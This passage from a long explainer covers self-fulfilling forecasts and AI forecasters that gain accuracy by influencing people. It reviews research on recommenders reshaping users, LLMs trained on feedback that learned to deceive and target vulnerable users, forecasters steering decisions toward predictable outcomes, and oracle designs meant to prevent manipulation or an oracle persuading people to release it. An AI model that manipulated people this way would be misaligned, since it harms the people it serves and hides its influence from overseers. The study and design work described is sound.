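This is the normal case, not a rare exception. With the Brier loss, the best announcement between 0 and 1 must satisfy

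p − g(p) = (slope of g at p) × (p − 0.5).

For Ana, the slope at 0.04 is about 0.183, and multiplying it by −0.46 gives the miss, −0.084. A correct forecast has a miss of zero, so either the reaction function must be exactly flat at that point or the forecast must be exactly 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such a coincidence has probability zero if the reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution. Their result covers every twice-differentiable strictly proper scoring rule, but not forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.

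The formula also gives the direction of the error. The forecaster exaggerates, moving away from one half, when people follow forecasts (a positive slope), and understates when they react against them (a negative slope). For example, if the only correct forecast is 0.75 and each extra point announced lowers the outcome by 0.2 points, the forecaster does best by announcing about 0.714, and the resulting chance is about 0.757.

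Since p is never more than 0.5 away from one half, the miss is at most half the steepest slope. If a ten-point rise in the forecast never moves the outcome by more than one point, the AI's highest-scoring forecast will be wrong by at most five points. Its distance from the correct forecast can be slightly larger, up to about 5.6 points. As the slope approaches 1, this second limit grows until it no longer constrains the forecast, as in the example where the forecaster announced 1 instead of 0.7.

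### How large the errors were in simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated the best announcements for many invented reaction functions. For two outcomes, they used linear functions, varying the slope from 0 to 1 and the position of the correct forecast. For slopes up to 0.5, the worst cases reached the theoretical limit. For example, if the correct forecast is two-thirds and the slope is 0.4, the forecaster does best by announcing that the event is certain, even though the event's chance is then 80%. At higher slopes, the largest error shrinks because the outcome follows the forecast more closely.

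They then generated 1,000 random reaction functions for forecasts with five possible outcomes. The actual probabilities were an average of five random distributions, weighted by the forecast probabilities. For 52 of the functions, the search for the best announcement didn't finish within two minutes, which left 948.

The average miss was 0.100, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced and actual probabilities. That is about the same as overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. In a quarter of the cases the miss was more than 0.138. The miss correlated somewhat more strongly with how far the correct forecast was from giving all five outcomes equal probability (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31).

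The averages show that large errors don't depend on a carefully chosen example. We can't use them to estimate how wrong a real forecaster would be, because these reaction functions were random.

### Choosing a different scoring rule

For a question with two possible answers, a designer can make the error as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential scoring rule, which we can write for a single probability as

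score = e^(Kp) × (1/K + y − p), where a higher score is better.

This rule is proper, and the miss at its best announcement is the slope of g divided by K. With K = 100, the AI would announce about 0.822 to Ana, and her chance of preferring the country would be about 0.816.

The forecast is now almost correct, but the rule also makes the AI favour one of Ana's two possible futures. The expected score for a correct forecast p is e^(Kp)/K, which rises with p, so the AI scores best near the highest fixed point. If the designer had instead defined p as the probability that Ana prefers the city, which looks like only a change of label, the same formula would have led the AI to steer her towards preferring the city.

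The rule is also hard to use. With K = 100, a small error near 0.8 is penalized about 10²⁶ times as heavily as the same error near 0.2, so an AI trained with this rule might learn to be careful only about high probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any proper rule with a similar guarantee has this problem. The differences in penalties grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

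Suppose the AI forecasts whether Ana will prefer the country, the city or a suburb, and the designer knows only a limit on how strongly she reacts to the forecast. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule, however impractical, can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. When influence is weak, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee is at least proportional to that limit.

Boeken and colleagues prove a related impossibility result for conditional forecasts, such as forecasts of what will happen if a government imposes a lockdown. They and others have proposed ways to remove the incentive, but these require more than changing the formula for scoring a single forecaster against a single outcome.

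### Training that ignores the forecaster's influence

So far, the AI has chosen the announcement with the best expected score, taking its own influence into account. Many training methods, including repeated retraining, instead treat the outcome as if it would have been the same whatever the forecast. Programmers call this a stop-gradient. A gradient shows which small change would improve a learner's score, and a stop-gradient leaves out any improvement that would come from changing the outcome.

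Suppose the AI announces 0.4 to people in Ana's position, and 38.8% of them come to prefer the country. A learner with a stop-gradient lowers its forecast slightly to close the gap of 0.012 between the forecast and that share. A learner that takes its influence into account has an incentive in the same direction that is about ten times as strong, almost entirely because a lower forecast would make people more predictable. The first learner stops at 0.2, where the forecast matches the share, while the second continues to 0.04.

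Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe forecasting as a game between two players. The forecaster announces a forecast and tries to match the world, while the other player represents the world and responds to the forecast. If each player treats the other's move as given, the only equilibria are fixed points. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call this kind of equilibrium performative stability. If the forecaster instead moves first and plans for the response, it chooses the forecast with the best score, which is usually not a fixed point.

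Ordinary training on outcomes can have the same effect as a stop-gradient. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) reports a method of this general kind, in which a language model produces several lines of reasoning and training favours those whose forecasts came closer to the outcome. If the two forecasts being compared are scored against the same outcome, neither can beat the other by having changed that outcome.

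The result would be different if the company tried different announcements on different groups and kept whichever scored best. A thousand people who heard 0.04 would produce a lower average loss than a thousand who heard 0.2, so the company would keep 0.04. Treutlein and Hudson point out that some standard methods of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) work like this. Two companies with the same scoring rule and the same people could therefore end up with different forecasts.

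With a stop-gradient, as with repeated retraining, the fixed point the learner reaches depends on where it starts, so an AI that begins at Ana's baseline would settle on 0.2. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such a learner safer because its forecasts are honest and it doesn't select a fixed point to serve any goal. That is an advantage if an AI might otherwise search for whatever makes people easiest to predict. But a fixed point reached by accident still affects Ana, and nobody has checked that it is a good one.

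A developer also can't be sure that a model trained in this way will go on ignoring its influence. A model that learns from records of past events never sees a case in which its own forecast changed the outcome. Rubi and Johannes explain in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that a forecaster that ignores its influence and one that would exploit it can give the same answers on all of that data. The two behave differently only once people act on their forecasts. Rubi and Johannes think that training is unlikely to produce a forecaster that ignores all its effects by default, and they don't know how to make that more likely.

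They find it more plausible that training produces a myopic forecaster, which tries to make each prediction accurate without considering its effect on later ones. Myopia would stop the AI from giving Ana one bad forecast to make the next ten easier. It wouldn't necessarily stop the AI from announcing 0.04, since that improves the score on the current forecast.

### Becoming predictable by following predictions

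People could become more predictable even if the forecaster gets no reward for it. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued this about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine in one of his stories that only makes predictions. He was replying in the discussion of *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019), which questioned whether such a machine would make self-fulfilling prophecies by default.

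Demski imagines someone who often asks the machine what they are going to do, and then does it if they can see how. The first predictions are based on the person's habits. But following them makes the person's behaviour slightly more regular, so the machine's next predictions are more definite, and following those makes the behaviour more regular still. The machine learns to repeat the predictions that work best as suggestions, because those are the most likely to come true.

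Suppose a man asks the machine every Friday how he will spend his Saturday. He gardens on 40% of Saturdays, more often than he does anything else, so the machine mentions gardening first. He takes this as a reason to garden. After a few months he gardens on 60% of Saturdays, and the machine predicts it with more confidence. The machine never tried to make him a gardener or compared how predictable he would be with different hobbies. Demski argues that the machine and the person together push towards predictability, even though the machine's learning rule doesn't optimize for it.

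Ana's curve can produce the same drift. When the AI re-forecasts from 0.4, it only corrects its last error at each step, but by the time its forecast reaches 0.2, its expected loss has fallen from 0.238 to 0.160. Most of that improvement comes from Ana becoming more predictable.

The drift could also make someone harder to predict, if their only stable fixed point were 0.5 and the same corrections started at 0.8. Demski's argument is strongest for people who treat a prediction as advice, because a definite prediction is easier to follow than a vague one.

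The process could also happen inside the machine. If the machine learned to anticipate how the man would respond, it could skip the intermediate months and immediately predict gardening with high confidence. Demski notes that this is less reliable than deliberately searching for fixed points, but would still tend to find them.

### Learners that change their own data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether learning algorithms exploit their influence when their designers didn't intend them to. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there, and examines which changes to training would reveal it.

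In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no randomness in the next round. The learner can make one bad prediction now to get an easier problem later. It passes if it keeps predicting close to 0.

The second test uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

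| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The designers set the learner's objective to the current reward alone, so it should defect every time. Cooperating would show that it was giving up current reward to improve its future rounds.

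Learners trained only by gradient descent almost always passed both tests. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning algorithms. It trains several learners together and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that happened to predict above 0.5 in one round would face an easier problem in the next, score well and get copied. The scoring rule had not changed, and no individual learner had to plan ahead. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

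One type of learner failed even without copying. It estimated the value of each move from its past rewards. It usually repeated its last move, so its rewards for cooperating came mostly from rounds that followed cooperation, which made cooperating look better than it was. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site, which is closer to Ana's situation because users' interests could change. A recommender chose which type of article to put at the top of the page and was scored on how accurately it predicted what users would click. Seeing an article at the top always increased a user's interest in its topic. Users who liked what they saw came back more often, while others drifted away. The recommender could therefore raise its accuracy by learning about its users, by changing their interests or by driving away those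 who were hard to predict.

Over 20 trials, recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner than ordinary ones. They also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly accurate before it can benefit from this incentive.

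Recommendations change people in the simulation by design, so it can't show how much real news sites change their readers. It does show that a change to the training method can increase the effect while the stated goal stays the same. A company that checked only its scoring rule would miss the increase.

### Tests with forecasters, people and language models

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, trained small neural networks to give forecasts to a simulated decision-maker. The decision-maker received a forecast of the outcome of each of its eight possible actions. It then chose an action at random, with a higher probability for actions whose forecasts looked better. Hudson deliberately kept the effect of the forecasts on this choice in the training signal instead of removing it with a stop-gradient.

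The networks learned to steer the decision-maker towards actions with predictable results. Their forecasts for the actions it took became more accurate, but their forecasts across all eight actions improved at first and then became much less accurate. The decision-maker's results stopped improving sooner, and at a lower level, than with a training method designed to remove the incentive to steer. The problem also reinforced itself, because training pushed the networks to discourage actions they forecast poorly, which weakened the incentive to correct those forecasts.

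Developers wouldn't normally include this effect on purpose, but Hudson lists four other ways it could arise. A model might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. Competition between models or companies might favour forecasters that influence outcomes. A model trained only on historical data might start using its influence once it has some. Or developers might train powerful models without gradients.

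*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows experimentally that changing people can make predictions about them more accurate. Developers who train AI systems on human judgements use mathematical models of how people state preferences. The researchers influenced people to answer in the way a particular model assumed. That model predicted their answers more accurately than it predicted a control group's, although nobody had improved it. The researchers did this openly, to get data they could interpret with the models, but a forecaster scored on accuracy would benefit in the same way.

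The clearest evidence from language models concerns rewards for approval, not accuracy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models to earn positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

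A forecaster that learned the same selectivity would be hard to detect. It could give accurate forecasts to people whose preferences barely respond to them, and exaggerate only to people as suggestible as Ana. If such people made up 2% of its users, missing by 8.4 percentage points on each of them would change the average error across all users by less than 0.2 points.

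## Ways to take the choice of fixed point away from the forecaster

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy can exaggerate to make Ana more predictable, and it can choose which of several correct forecasts she hears. Since 2017, researchers have proposed designs that would prevent one or both of these.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed the counterfactual oracle, which is designed never to gain anything from an answer that people read. Armstrong and O'Rourke were worried that an extremely intelligent oracle might word its answers to persuade people to release it from confinement, a more dramatic problem than a bad forecast.

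Whenever someone asks a question, there is a small chance that the system hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic process then waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people see what it wrote. The reward is therefore

reward = I × S(outcome, answer),

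where S is the scoring rule and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Only unread answers count, so the oracle does best by answering as if nobody will read it. An unread answer can't affect the outcome, which restores the condition that makes a proper scoring rule reward honesty. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which nothing in the actual world affects the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

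This oracle would tell Ana 0.4, her baseline. She has only one baseline, so there is nothing left to choose, and exaggeration earns nothing.

But Ana does read the answer, and her baseline is not a fixed point. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the resulting error by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody sees the prediction, each company earns a set amount between 0 and 25. If the prediction is public, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error on unread predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. A company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 if the network publishes a prediction of 6. The correct public prediction is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

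Heitzig objects that anyone who reads the answer knows its premise, that nobody will read it, is false, so the answer describes a world the reader isn't in. How much this matters depends on the reaction function. Ana's chance becomes 38.8% instead of 40%, a difference nobody would notice. But the companies earn 30% more than the oracle predicted, and contrary Ana would have a 90% chance after an announced 40%.

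For some questions, people need the baseline. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want predictions that turn out false because we acted on them. A town deciding whether to evacuate needs to know how many people a flood would kill if nobody left. Ana might also like to know where her preference was heading before she asked, provided the AI explains that this is what 0.4 means.

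The oracle is also hard to train for a question like Ana's. It learns only from erasures, so if the system hides 1% of its answers, a thousand people in her position give it ten outcomes to learn from, each after five years. Someone also has to measure those outcomes as carefully as if people had read the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, where the answer is useful only if doctors still test the treatment after an erasure. The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids hiding real answers because its erasures happen only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning, but the quality of its answers then depends on the accuracy of that model.

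Armstrong and O'Rourke add that after an erasure, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle. If people did, the first oracle would predict a world in which they had read the second one's answer. This would be a serious problem for Ana, who would probably try another AI assistant if the first gave her no answer. Her "baseline" would then include her reaction to the other assistant's forecast, and that assistant would have chosen the fixed point.

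Their paper's second design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that seem safe. They warn against using it where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely by naming it, because the oracle is then "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". This warning would apply in Ana's case if the list were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

### Making forecasters compete

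Hudson lets people read the forecasts but changes what a forecaster can gain from influencing them. The method starts with conditional predictions. A decision-maker asks what would happen after each possible action, then takes the action that looks best. If forecasts affect the outcome only through the choice of action, the forecast for a given action can't change what would happen after that action.

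A forecaster can still influence which action people take. In Hudson's example, a hospital can give extra care that cuts a type of patient's risk of dying from 90% to 20%. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the hospital gives the care, and the expected Brier loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital gives none. Its honest forecast of 90% for untreated patients then has an expected loss of 0.09, because their deaths are easier to predict. No patient gets the extra care, so nobody finds out about the lie. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that with a single forecaster, every scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can fail in this way when people always take the action that looks best.

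Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and subtract from each one's score the average score of the others. With two forecasters, A and B,

A's result = A's score − B's score.

The competition between the two forecasters is zero-sum. Suppose both know the true risks. If the hospital withholds care, each can forecast 90% and lose 0.09. If it gives care, each can forecast 20% and lose 0.16. The difference between their losses is zero in both cases. Making the outcome more predictable helps B exactly as much as it helps A, so A can get ahead only by forecasting the risk under the action the hospital takes more accurately than B does.

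The hospital also needs a rule for conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main version, it considers only the most favourable forecast for each action. If A says that 95% will die even with care and B honestly says 20%, the hospital uses B's figure and gives the care. A then does worse than B by 0.75², or about 0.56. If both forecasters told this lie, either could do better by switching to the truth. If both exaggerated the benefits of a bad action, either could do better than the other by correcting its own forecast. The decision wouldn't change, because the other's exaggeration would still determine it.

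Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this competition, people take the action they most prefer and every forecast for that action is honest. Another theorem shows that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this for all possible preferences. Hudson concludes that honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident.

Hudson tested the method in the simulation where ordinary forecasters had learned to steer a decision-maker towards predictable actions. Some of the new forecasters competed against a copy that always gave the same forecast. Others competed against a slightly different version of themselves, which Hudson made by randomly switching off parts of the network. Both kinds became more accurate across all eight actions, and the decision-maker did better with them.

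In a second experiment, Hudson tried to train steering out of forecasters that had already learned it. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as a stop-gradient, as expected, since the two produce nearly the same training signal. Competition between slightly different forecasts worked faster and removed more of the steering. The networks were small and the setting was artificial, so the results support the theory but don't show that the method works on large models.

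The theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If B knows nothing and always forecasts 50%, its Brier loss is 0.25 whatever happens. Subtracting that constant doesn't change A's incentives, so A again gains from steering.

Conditional forecasts also have to capture every way the forecast can influence the outcome. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with an epidemic. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents one. No unconditional forecast is correct, but "a large outbreak without distancing, a small one with it" is correct whatever the officials do. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which things can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed only when the forecast can affect the outcome solely through the condition.

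Ana could ask how likely she is to prefer the country if she spends one weekend a month there, and if she doesn't. But if the AI says 90% for the weekends, she may arrive expecting to love the place and pay more attention to the quiet than to the closed pub. If it says 30%, she might come home from the same weekends with a different preference. Each of her two questions could then have several correct answers, just as her original question did. She could make the conditions more detailed, but she can't list everything she will think and feel over five years. Hudson's method also assumes that people already know which outcomes they prefer, whereas the outcome Ana is asking about is itself a preference.

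Competition can help with her original question too, if the rival forecasts in private. Suppose the AI announces p to Ana, and a rival who has heard p then makes a forecast that she never sees. The rival can forecast g(p) exactly, so its expected Brier loss is just the uncertainty of the outcome. The AI's loss is that same uncertainty plus the squared miss, and subtracting one from the other leaves

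(g(p) − p)².

The AI now receives a penalty of 0.007 for announcing 0.04 and no penalty for announcing 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Boeken and colleagues get a similar result without a rival by scoring the AI on an estimate of the gap between its forecast and the probability that the forecast brings about. For example, if two people in Ana's position independently hear the forecast p and their outcomes are y₁ and y₂, the average value of (p − y₁)(p − y₂) is the square of this gap.

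These scores remove the reward for making Ana predictable, so the AI no longer has a reason to exaggerate. But the three correct forecasts of her preferences now get the same score, so the choice among them has to depend on something other than accuracy.

### Separating the prediction from the choice

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives these two jobs to different parts of a system called the Scientist AI. A trained model, the Predictor, estimates probabilities, and separate code, the Scaffold, decides what to tell people.

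The Predictor is trained on a fixed set of data to give the probabilities that follow from those data and a broad set of starting assumptions. Its training may not reward or select a version of the Predictor for the effects of its answers. This rules out giving the answers 0.04 and 0.2 to different groups of people and keeping whichever version scores better. If the developers later learn what those people came to prefer, they may add this to the data for a future Predictor as ordinary observations.

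A Predictor trained in this way can still predict the effects of its own answers. For example, the Scaffold can query it for the probability that Ana will prefer the country if the system's announcement is set to 0.8. The Predictor treats the announcement as an intervention, imposed from outside, and not as evidence about Ana. Otherwise it might infer that the system would announce 0.8 only to someone who already loved villages, and so overestimate the announcement's effect. By repeating the query for every possible announcement, the Scaffold can estimate Ana's whole reaction function. Each query has a single answer, so the Predictor never has to choose a fixed point.

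The choice comes when the Scaffold decides what to announce. Its announcement q should satisfy a consistency constraint:

q = Q(y | x, do(announcement = q)).

Q is the Predictor's probability, y is the statement that Ana will prefer the country, x is what the system knows about her, and "do" marks an intervention. The equation is the 1954 condition g(p) = p, with the Predictor's estimate in place of the true g. If no announcement satisfies it, as with contrary Ana, the Scaffold can announce the one that comes closest. If several announcements satisfy it, the Scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit.

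Bengio and colleagues suggest criteria such as good calibration on existing data, a small gap between the two sides of the constraint, and a low predicted probability of some specified harm. Calibration doesn't distinguish between Ana's three fixed points, and the gap is zero for all of them, so the choice depends on the predicted probability of harm, and somebody has to specify that harm.

Suppose one designer defines the harm as Ana losing touch with her closest friends, and the Predictor estimates that the risk is 10% if she hears no forecast, 7% if she hears 0.2 and 15% if she hears 0.8. The Scaffold then announces 0.2. Another designer defines the harm as Ana living with constant noise and stress, which is more likely if she stays in the city, so this designer's Scaffold announces 0.8. Both designers wrote down their criteria in advance, and an audit would find that each system followed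 its own criterion.

The Scaffold can also withhold its answer. It does so when a safety check called the Guardrail finds that releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of the harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by at least a set threshold compared with giving no answer. If releasing a forecast of 0.8 would raise the probability of the harm from 10% to 15%, the log-odds would rise by 0.46. A threshold of 0.3 would block that forecast and a threshold of 0.5 would allow it, so the outcome also depends on the designer's choice of threshold.

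Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that defining the harm is a value judgement for humans and that they don't resolve it. They argue that the definition needn't be perfect for their purposes, because it affects only the Guardrail and their safety analysis. This defence is reasonable when the harm is something like an AI escaping human control, which most people would recognise as bad. It is much weaker in Ana's case, because the definition alone determines which forecast she hears.

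Their main theorem doesn't help her either. It limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would raise the risk of the specified harm too far even with the Guardrail in place. That chance is small if such Predictors are rare among those with a similar training loss and training doesn't favour them. Both assumptions are plausible for harms that would take thousands of coordinated errors. But announcing 0.8 instead of 0.2 requires no error, because either forecast would be correct if announced.

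Another of their requirements, which comes closer to the problem, is that training must be neutral between futures that the starting assumptions treat as interchangeable. They illustrate this with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. Any forecast between 25% and 75% that it will move right is self-fulfilling, so a forecaster could steer the number anywhere. A neutral Predictor could not steer it towards +10 from both sides, because it would also have to steer it equally towards −10. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. This requirement gives Ana little protection, because her baseline of 0.4 already favours the city, so country and city are not interchangeable for her.

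So under this design, whoever writes the criteria chooses which future to promote, instead of the forecaster, but the choice is no easier. This is an improvement on a learner that settles at 0.2 only because it started at 0.4, since people can read a written criterion and object to it, which they can't do with a preference hidden in a trained model. So far the design is a list of requirements with arguments for them. It would need data on how people like Ana respond to forecasts, and hardly any exists yet.

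### Reporting a range

Heitzig proposes that the oracle announce a set of probabilities instead of selecting one fixed point. A mathematical rule determines the set.

An obvious requirement is that the probability after people hear the set should be inside it. This is too weak, because "between 0% and 100%" always passes. It also leaves the forecaster a choice, because for the startup founder, both the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 pass.

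Heitzig therefore asks for more. Let f(C) be the probability that comes about when people hear the set C. For a set with one number in it, this is the ordinary reaction function, so f({p}) = g(p). For the empty set, which stands for giving no answer, it is the baseline. A set C is strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Someone who hears a range may settle on only part of it, C′. The equation requires that the result is in the set whichever part they settle on, and that every number in the set could come about this way. The baseline is always in the set because C′ can be empty.

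Many sets may satisfy this equation, and Heitzig's rule is to announce the smallest. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that a smallest one exists. The proof relies only on the fact that adding numbers to C never removes any from F(C), where F(C) is the right-hand side of the equation. A set C is called safe if it contains F(C). The full range from 0 to 1 is always safe.

1. Let L be the set of numbers that belong to every safe set.
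2. L is contained in each safe set C, so F(L) is contained in F(C), and therefore in C. Since this holds for every safe set, F(L) is contained in L, which makes L safe.
3. Applying F to both sides, F(F(L)) is contained in F(L), so F(L) is safe too. L is contained in every safe set, so it is contained in F(L).
4. L and F(L) contain each other, so they are equal. Every other solution is also a safe set, so L is the smallest.

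Unlike the 1954 proofs, this one doesn't require the reaction function to be continuous, so it gives an answer even for contrary Ana. If her baseline is 0.4 and any announcement moves her to either 0.1 or 0.9, her set is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9.

In the startup example, Heitzig supposes that ambiguity unsettles the founder, so a wide forecast range moves her chance of success towards the baseline of 0.4. The smallest set then contains roughly everything from 0.10 to 0.26, plus scattered numbers such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. A set with gaps like this is awkward to announce, so Heitzig also considers a version that allows only unbroken intervals.

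Heitzig proves that the smallest interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated re-forecasting from the baseline would reach, provided two conditions hold. The reaction function must be continuous and never fall as the forecast rises, and forecasting a range must never shift people's preferences further than forecasting the individual numbers in it would.

Ana's curve meets the first condition, and we can assume she meets the second. Re-forecasting from her baseline of 40% leads down to 20%, and the interval has to include every step on the way, so the AI tells her that her chance of preferring the country is between 20% and 40%. If she takes this to mean 30%, the chance becomes 28.5%, and if she takes it to mean 40%, it becomes 38.8%. If she ignores the answer, the chance stays at 40%, so the range is correct in all three cases.

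It also leaves out 0.5 and 0.8, which are correct forecasts too. Heitzig offers a variant in which the forecaster announces the smallest self-consistent set containing the baseline and every fixed point. For Ana, this is the range from 0.2 to 0.8. The table shows how the two answers would change if her baseline were different.

| Baseline | Smallest interval | Smallest interval with every fixed point |
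|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 0.49 | 0.2 to 0.49 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.9 |

When the baseline rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the smallest interval changes to one that doesn't overlap with the old one. Estimating a share near one half to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 people who haven't heard a forecast. If most people consult AI systems about their futures, it may be hard to find that many. An error in the baseline or a small deliberate adjustment to it could decide whether Ana hears that she will probably stay attached to the city or that she will probably come to prefer the country.

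Heitzig argues that the other fixed points can be left out because someone who starts from the baseline and keeps re-asking will never reach them. That is true, but Ana asks only once. An announcement of 0.8 would come true for her just as surely as one of 0.2, and the smallest interval doesn't show this. The wider range at least shows her how open the question is, though it gives her little other information. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better.

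The two rules would also affect her differently. Suppose Ana acts on the midpoint of any range she hears, which the theorem's conditions allow. If she hears "20% to 40%", she acts on 30% and has a 28.5% chance of preferring the country. If she hears "20% to 80%", she acts on 50% and has a 50% chance of preferring it. Both ranges are correct, but the designer's choice of rule changes that chance by 21.5 percentage points.

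The designer's choice between these rules is at least general. Neither rule refers to the country or the city, and swapping the two labels gives the same answer, which wasn't true of the exponential scoring rule. A designer who had to pick one rule for all questions and users would find it hard to use that choice to push Ana in particular. This doesn't settle whether a fixed rule is enough to avoid manipulation.

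Heitzig suggests that the Scaffold in the Scientist AI use his rule to make its choice. The Predictor would estimate how people respond to each possible range, and a search outside the Predictor would find the smallest self-consistent one. Developers could still score the Predictor's individual probabilities in the ordinary way, so they wouldn't need a scoring rule for ranges. But they would only observe how people respond to the range the system announced, so the Predictor's estimates for all the other ranges, on which the search depends, would be extrapolations.

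### Telling people that there is a choice

Abram Demski, who wrote the Predict-O-Matic story, doubts that a forecaster can avoid making decisions, because a prediction affects the world once people look at it. He argues that a system that ignored its own influence would be safer in some ways, but could make harmful self-fulfilling prophecies by accident if many people trusted it. He thinks forecasting systems should be as open as possible with users that there are several fixed points, and should leave the important decisions to people, but will still have to take some responsibility for the decisions they can't avoid.

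In Ana's case, the AI would explain that a forecast of 20% and a forecast of 80% would each be accurate if she believed it, and that her chance would have been about 40% if she had never asked. This is more informative than a range from 20% to 80%, which doesn't show that the two ends are stable or that the difference between them comes from her own response to the forecast.

The explanation might also make Ana take any forecast less seriously, because she now knows that the AI could have given her a different number and been just as correct. Suppose it halves how far each forecast moves her from her baseline. Her reaction function is then never steep enough to have several fixed points, and the only correct forecast is about 0.387. The AI's statement that several forecasts would come true is therefore a self-defeating forecast.

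## How far forecasts and AI conversations move what people want

Ana has three correct forecasts only because her reaction function is steep enough to have an average slope of 1 between any two of those forecasts. A researcher can measure the slope by showing different people different numbers, chosen at random, and comparing what they then want. Comparing people who hear a forecast with people who hear none isn't enough, because it gives only one point on the curve and its distance from the baseline.

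Many experiments also measure something other than preferences. In *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* (Petropoulos Petalas, van Schie and Hendriks Vettehen, 2017), 40 people played a game in which they earned money by inflating a virtual balloon but risked bursting it. Messages forecasting better or worse odds changed how much risk people took, and the change lasted even though the odds stayed the same. But the messages may have changed only beliefs, because players who think the odds have improved will take more risks even if their preferences haven't changed.

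### Polls with random results

*Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?* (Rothschild and Malhotra, 2014) comes close to measuring a reaction function. The researchers asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a referendum. Later in the survey, they told participants what percentage of Americans supported each policy, supposedly according to the best available polls, and asked again. They had picked the percentages at random, from 20% to 80%, and they told participants the real figures at the end.

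The table shows how much more support people expressed after reading 80% than after reading 20%. Dividing by 60 gives the average slope.

| | Extra support (points) | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| All three policies | 8.1 | 0.14 |
| Free trade agreements | 13.5 | 0.23 |
| Fewer troops in Afghanistan | 6.3 | 0.10 |
| Public financing of elections | 3.5 | 0.06 |
| People exactly undecided beforehand | 18.8 | 0.31 |

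Of the three policies taken separately, only free trade showed a statistically significant effect. It was also the policy on which people had the weakest opinions and the least idea of what others thought. People who were certain of their view hardly moved. In the invented election with three correct polls, each published point moved the result by 1.5 points, about eleven times the average effect here.

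Support could rise more steeply than average over part of the range, perhaps around 50%, where a minority becomes a majority. Even then, if a higher published figure never lowers support, two correct polls between 20% and 80% can be at most 8.1 points apart, because support has to rise by the whole distance between them, and that distance can't exceed the total rise. At the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the limit is about 12.6 points. By comparison, Ana's lowest and highest correct forecasts are 60 points apart.

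The same average could also come from a few very suggestible people. Suppose one person in seven fully backs a policy if the poll shows support above a personal threshold and fully rejects it otherwise, while everyone else ignores polls. If the thresholds are evenly spread, the average slope is again 0.14, but each suggestible person has two self-fulfilling forecasts, 0% and 100%. Rothschild and Malhotra found that very few people changed their answers drastically, which is evidence against this explanation.

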